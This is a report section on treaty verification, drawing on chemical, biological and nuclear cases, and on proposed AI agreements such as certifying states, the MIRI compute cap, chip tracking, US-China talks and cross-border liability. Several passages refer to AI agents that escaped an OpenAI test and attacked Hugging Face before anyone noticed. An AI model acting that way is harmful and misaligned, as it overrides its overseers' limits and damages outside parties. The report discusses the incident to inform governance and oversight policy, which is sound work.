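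*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies missed a chance to request an inspection in April 2018. They instead bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. An inspection would have been more clearly legal than the bombing, but it might not have found much. The OPCW sent a team to Douma anyway, which had to wait in Damascus for a week before it could reach the site of the attack.

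### Syria

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, which US intelligence said killed more than 1,000 people. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Syrian forces later used sarin and chlorine against their own people.

From 2014 onwards, OPCW inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration and repeatedly said they could not accept it as complete. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the UN inquiry that was naming those responsible for attacks. But Russia has no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted in 2018 to let the organisation name those responsible itself. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical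 weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

None of this made President Bashar al-Assad reveal the rest. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government opened the country to inspectors, who suspected that more than 100 further sites had been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Syria regained its vote in July and destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August under OPCW supervision. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that these bombs were empty, and that 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration were still open. In early November an OPCW team identified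 more equipment that it believes belonged to the programme, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

In both the Soviet Union and Syria, much of the secret programme came to light only after insiders talked or the government fell. Inspectors in Syria still removed 1,300 tonnes that Assad could otherwise have used, and they reported publicly for a decade that his declaration was wrong. The biological treaty gave nobody the job of reporting on the Soviet Union in this way.

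Russia is a harder case for the OPCW. It finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. Six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The few grams of poison needed for an assassination are much harder to find than an arsenal.

### What makes a ban easier to verify

Armies that planned to fight with chemical weapons needed thousands of tonnes, which take large plants to make and guarded depots to store. Inspectors can count shells and watch them burn. Biological stocks are much less useful to count, because microbes multiply. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 30 minutes in good conditions. In 20 hours it could divide 40 times, which gives

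2⁴⁰ ≈ 1 trillion bacteria, or about one gram.

Another ten hours would in theory produce a tonne, given a large enough tank and enough nutrients. A state could therefore destroy all but one vial of its stock before an inspection and start again afterwards.

Inspectors also have to recognise weapons work. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, and its breakdown products can remain in soil for years. But a tank that grows anthrax for a weapon can also grow it for a vaccine, and the biological weapons treaty allows research on defences against biological attack. Suppose 5 of 5,000 biological sites are secretly making weapons, and inspections catch half of them but wrongly flag 2% of the innocent ones. Inspecting every site would uncover two or three weapons sites and raise about 100 false alarms. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, as it might be where a chemical test gives a clear answer, there would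 be only about five.

Industry's attitude also mattered. Chemical companies helped design the inspections and tested them in their own plants. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, and they wanted their governments in the treaty because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. They had more to lose, because an inspector who swabbed a production tank could carry away the engineered microbe that a product depended on.

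Biological inspection can work if inspectors have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors sweeping access to Iraq, which denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not explain where much of this had gone. It admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, and a defection the next month exposed more of it. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and no state has accepted such inspections voluntarily.

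A ban is therefore easiest to verify when the banned thing is bulky, slow to replace and easy to tell apart from legitimate work, and when inspectors can check it without learning valuable secrets. Supporters of AI treaties hope computing hardware will meet these conditions.

### Whether the treaties changed what states did

Both treaties require members to ban the weapons in their own law, which extends the ban to individuals. Making sarin was not a crime in Japan when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released it in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Parliament outlawed it the following month, and Japan joined the chemical treaty that year. Even Kiribati, a Pacific state with no chemical arsenal, has a law to implement that treaty. Other states still have work to do on their laws, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reports that several African states have asked for help with their laws on biological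 weapons.

The treaties also strengthened the norm that no decent government has these weapons. Hardly any government now admits to wanting them, and even Assad denied using them. This shows that having them openly now harms a government, but a government can still keep them secretly and lie about it.

It is harder to show that the biological treaty changed any state's conduct. The United States gave up its weapons before the treaty existed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how, at about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around new biotechnology. The treaty may have stopped smaller countries from starting programmes, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it, and many might not have wanted a programme anyway.

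There is better evidence for the chemical treaty, though not all of the 72,304 tonnes count in its favour. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of America's ageing stockpile in 1985, years before the treaty. India provides stronger evidence. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that neither had chemical weapons, but when India joined the treaty in 1997 it declared more than 1,000 tonnes and then destroyed them. It had little apparent reason to do this without the treaty.

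No one can say how much of the difference between the treaties is due to inspectors. Chemical weapons are less useful against troops with masks and protective suits, so armies had less reason to keep them. The chemical treaty also took effect after the Cold War, so the OPCW never had to inspect the Soviet Union.

### Leaving a treaty

Both weapons treaties also let a member withdraw on about three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. No state has left either one.

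North Korea did leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar withdrawal clause. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. They demanded access to two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and North Korea announced its withdrawal the next month. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed it had to wait only one more day. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was legal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

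The inspectors did their job in 1992, when their samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. But the treaty left the response to the Security Council, which in 1993 only called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea was also able to run its reactor and train its scientists while it was a member, and it kept both when it left. A longer notice period would have given other governments more time to react, but it could not have made them agree on a response.

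## International agreements on AI, proposed and signed

No treaty in force limits what a frontier developer may train or release. Researchers have proposed several, which differ mainly in what inspectors would examine. Under one proposal, inspectors would assess how well each government supervises its developers, while under another they would count and monitor the chips that developers use.

### Certifying states

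*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies, against international standards for overseeing AI. Governments would meet the standards through their own licensing and liability laws, which their officials would enforce against developers.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on states that failed certification. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chain involved AI from an uncertified state, and could stop exporting specialised chips to such states. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could require a state to adopt both bans.

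Foreign inspectors would be judging the national regulator, so they would not need to see a developer's models. After the attack on Hugging Face, they could have asked which American agency had the authority to make OpenAI monitor its tests. No federal agency licenses frontier developers, so the United States might well have failed the inspection.

The proposal borrows from three international bodies that already check governments.

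| Body | What it checks | What can happen to a state that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Whether the state supervises its airlines properly | Other governments restrict its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | Whether the state supervises ships that fly its flag | Foreign ports inspect its ships more often and detain unsafe ones |
| Financial Action Task Force | Whether the state acts against money laundering | It goes on a public list, and foreign banks become wary of it |

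These penalties can harm a country's economy. From May 2021 to September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States because the American regulator had found that Mexico's regulator fell short of the aviation standards. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force puts it on its "grey list". But powerful states may escape these penalties. In 2016 the task force's evaluators gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns shell companies, yet the country never went on the grey list.

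An import ban would be harder to enforce for AI, because a customs officer can see which flag a ship flies but can't tell from a shirt which model helped to design it. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced a similar problem. They banned imports of the chemicals from non-members and considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Certified states might do better to ban AI services from uncertified states, since an online service usually has an identifiable provider.

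Such a ban could also conflict with trade law. In the 1990s the United States refused shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled in 1998 that such a ban could be lawful, but that the United States had applied it unfairly by expecting other countries to copy its rules and by refusing shrimp from boats that did protect turtles if their country lacked a certificate. After the United States made its rules more flexible, the appeal body accepted them in 2001. A careful AI developer in an uncertified state would have the same complaint as the fishermen who protected turtles but whose shrimp was refused.

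### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty, which might last for decades, would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

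| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips together with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models.

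The draft agreement would work only if it covered every country. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and use sanctions, export controls and visa bans against states that refused to join. Amodei would start with democratic countries, so he and MIRI disagree about whom to ask first as well as how much to stop.

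### What sixteen chips can do

Assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which is roughly 40% of its top speed at a common level of precision. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach the point where monitoring begins, they need

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. To reach the ban at 10²⁴ they need a hundred times as long, about five years. At lower precision they might take half the time.

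Under the chip limit, a single unmonitored cluster would therefore take a very long time to break the ban, but it could easily exceed 10²² FLOP without permission. A cheat could also link many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together as well as a single machine. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but even at a tenth of the speed they would need only six months. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the hardware would cost $50 million, which many governments and companies could afford. Each cluster would look legal, so inspectors would have to notice somebody buying 1,600 chips.

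### A fixed cap and better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, estimated somewhat faster progress. If the eight-month rate continued, a fixed cap on training compute would quickly become less effective at limiting what models can do.

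| Years after the cap starts | Compute that would match a 10²⁴ run using the original methods | Cap needed to keep capability the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 6 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²¹ |

After four years, a legal training run could match one that used about three times the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. After six years, the cap would have to fall below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring to offset the gain in efficiency, and 16 chips could reach that lower cap in under four days. But Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving of the compute needed, so the gain over four years could be from elevenfold to almost 800-fold.

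Scher and colleagues expect this problem and would let the coalition change the thresholds and ban research that makes frontier training more efficient. If the ban doubled the halving time to 16 months, the efficiency gain over four years would fall from 64-fold to eightfold. But a researcher can write a better algorithm on a sheet of paper, so inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers, much as Western governments depended on defectors to learn about Soviet biological weapons. The research ban is the weakest part of the draft, and without it the cap would have to fall so far that it covered ordinary computing.

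### Checking who is training what

Chips are easier to track than microbes. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. A register could record each chip as it leaves the factory and each sale after that.

Chips already in use are a bigger difficulty. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a register missed 1% of 140,000 chips, those 1,400 could perform 10²⁴ operations in three weeks. Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections.

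A trusted server can also help to verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind for its customers.

Finding the chips doesn't show what they are doing. The same chips train new models and run existing ones, much as one tank can grow anthrax for a weapon or a vaccine. Inspectors can look at the cables, since training a large model usually requires very fast connections between thousands of chips. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a more exact check. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training runs,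 and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same fingerprints. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 checks would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

However, the inspectors need the developer's code, data and model to repeat the training, and these are its most valuable secrets. They could do this in the developer's building, on a sealed computer that reports only whether the fingerprints match. No two rival states have yet agreed on a computer that both would trust.

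Chips that monitor themselves would reveal less. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already issue a signed statement about the software they are running. Future chips might report only that they had stayed within the rules, or stop working unless they regularly received permission. But a government that owns a chip can take it apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to break comparable protections on Intel and AMD processors and also undermined Nvidia's signed statements.

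| Method | How ready it is | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Feasible now for new chips; old and smuggled ones are hard to find | How many chips each owner has, and where |
| Site inspection | Possible now for counting chips; checks on training are still research | Potentially the model, data and code |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Basic features exist; none is secure against a hostile state | Very little, if both sides trust the design |

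Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms. Those mechanisms would matter most if a state left the agreement. A government with a million H100s could expel the inspectors and in theory perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about three days, leaving other governments little time to respond. If the chips needed new permission from both sides every day, the government would have to defeat the mechanisms before it could keep using them.

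Such locks would cause suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a lock designed only by the other.

### What governments have signed

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed it on the first day. Signing creates few obligations, and the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council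 of Europe members, have ratified it. None had ratified it by mid-2025.

The convention would do little about the dangers that concern MIRI. It sets no limits on training and provides for no inspectors. It does not cover national defence, and it lets members exempt activities that protect national security. Each member may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with their risks in some other way.

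It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption would probably have covered OpenAI's July tests until the agents got out, though a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover tests that might expose people's private data.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies that cover only civilian AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research each year without recommending particular policies, which could help governments agree on how large the risks are. Neither body can give orders to a state or a developer.

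### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under President Trump in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

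In November the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave the 27th as the date for the next round of US-China AI talks. Whether the meeting took place remains unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident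 channel* that each government first needs to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

The United States has no such federal requirement, and California's law requires developers to report to the state. Other governments have the same gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Reporting also depends on someone knowing about the incident, and OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack only after it had ended.

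Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even honest governments could interpret it differently, because they have not said which military actions it covers or how much a human must do.

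### Making courts enforce one another's judgments

A treaty could also support liability. A court can normally seize only assets in its own country. If a family in Brazil won damages from a developer whose money was all in China, a Chinese court would have to agree to enforce the judgment.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives examples of how quickly AI cases cross borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, which raised questions about which country's court should hear the case and which law it should apply. In another example, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model from Meta, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. The local company is probably liable, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled.

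The most general treaty on foreign judgments is the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, in force since September 2023. Its members include the European Union and Britain. By mid-2025 the United States had signed but not ratified it, and China had not signed. Even between members, the convention would be difficult to apply to much of the harm discussed in proposals for AI liability.

| Feature of an AI case | How the Hague convention treats it |
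|---|---|
| A model developed in one country injures someone in another | A judgment from the victim's country may not qualify, because the act that directly caused the injury must have happened there, unless the developer has another recognised link to that country |
| Agents copy code or steal credentials | The rule for injuries covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property |
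| A court awards punitive damages | Other members may refuse to enforce them |
| A state wins civil penalties | The convention covers only civil and commercial cases, so penalties probably fall outside it |

The rule on punitive damages would undermine Weil's proposal abroad. In his clinical trial example, a foreign court could enforce the award for each victim's $100,000 loss but refuse to enforce the additional $20 million in punitive damages.

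Courts sometimes enforce foreign judgments without a treaty. California and many other American states have statutes that let claimants collect compensation awarded by foreign courts, though not fines or penalties, so a French victim who won in France could often recover money from OpenAI. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, including a California judgment in Wuhan in 2017, but claimants cannot rely on this.

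The nuclear liability conventions offer a better model than the Hague convention. They generally give the courts of the country where an accident happened the sole right to hear claims, and other members must enforce the judgments. Tran considers these conventions and shared compensation funds as sources of ideas for AI. But a reactor accident has an obvious location, while a model trained in one country can run in a second and injure people in fifty others. The simplest rule would be to let victims sue at home and require other members to enforce the judgments. Developers would object that they could then face claims under almost every legal system in the world.

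A country can get part of the benefit of a treaty on judgments by itself if it requires any developer that sells there to keep insurance or assets within reach of its courts. This would not help against a developer that does no business there, such as one that publishes an open-weight model. A treaty would be most valuable in those cases, but the developer's own government would have to accept it. Tran does not propose a specific treaty because of the political and economic barriers to agreement.

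### Would a leading state agree?

The American government says it will not accept international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Bessent said the United States and China "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. In the same month, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

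China's government speaks more warmly of cooperation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China supports the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither statement commits China to limit training or admit inspectors. A country that is behind in AI also has an interest in international rules that might slow the leader.

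Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the current relationship between the United States and China can support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing.

An invented example shows what would have to change. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a joint slowdown at 50, and would be left with 0 after a catastrophe. If it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, a race without a catastrophe is worth

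0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

The government should then prefer the slowdown only if it puts the chance of a catastrophe above 34%. If it thinks the race is even, a race is worth 60 and the threshold falls to 17%. Two governments are therefore least likely to agree to a slowdown when both are confident of winning. If the government values a catastrophe at −1,000, because it might mean human extinction, a chance of about 2.4% is enough to favour the slowdown, even at 70% odds of winning.

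MIRI's case depends on that last calculation. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would not tolerate a 10% risk of extinction from any other technology, and that they will cooperate once they understand the danger. Their argument is reasonable if leaders come to believe the estimate, but neither government has acted as though it believes it. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. Opinion within the United States is divided, though. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

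A government that accepted the danger might still refuse an agreement because it expected the other side to cheat. Good verification would help, but the chip dispute may make verification harder. Bessent said that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips had been weak as China tried to build its own supply, which he thought was many years behind. If China succeeds, a register run by Western manufacturers would cover fewer of its chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Export controls can slow China down now but also make a later agreement harder for the United States to verify.

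Chinese leaders also have reasons to keep talking. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both countries promised more cooperation on AI at Shenzhen, while China was trying to prevent further chip restrictions. An agreement that combined limits on training with access to chips for permitted uses might interest Beijing more than one about safety alone. MIRI's draft allows for this kind of bargain, since it would offer member countries access to AI infrastructure.

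### Who would hold the power

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. They want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The coalition would also disrupt forbidden projects if necessary, so two governments could act against a country that had no vote on the rules.

Many countries would resent this. India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, partly because the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some ways for authoritarian power to grow, but think the present race creates more. They have a point, because the winner of a race to superintelligence might not need to share power with anybody. Still, monitoring researchers and their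 work would give governments tools they could use against critics.

A cap on training could also protect the companies that are already ahead. They could keep selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while newcomers could not legally train models on that scale. Newcomers might normally catch up through better algorithms, but the draft would restrict that research too. Governments could reduce the advantage by requiring the leading companies to license their models to rivals on fair terms. Licensing would not restore competition to build better models, which the cap is meant to prevent.

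Certifying states would favour countries that can afford a competent regulator. Poorer countries have made up much of the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, and a poor country that failed an AI inspection could lose both chips and export markets. Certified states could pay to train poorer countries' officials and give those countries time to comply before any trade ban. They would also need to let poorer countries help write the standards, or countries with large AI industries could choose rules that only their own companies could easily meet.

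Governments could reduce these dangers with a narrower agreement. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would leave more room for newcomers than a cap on training and would not need a council with power over the world's chips. But they would do less to control tests inside a company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.
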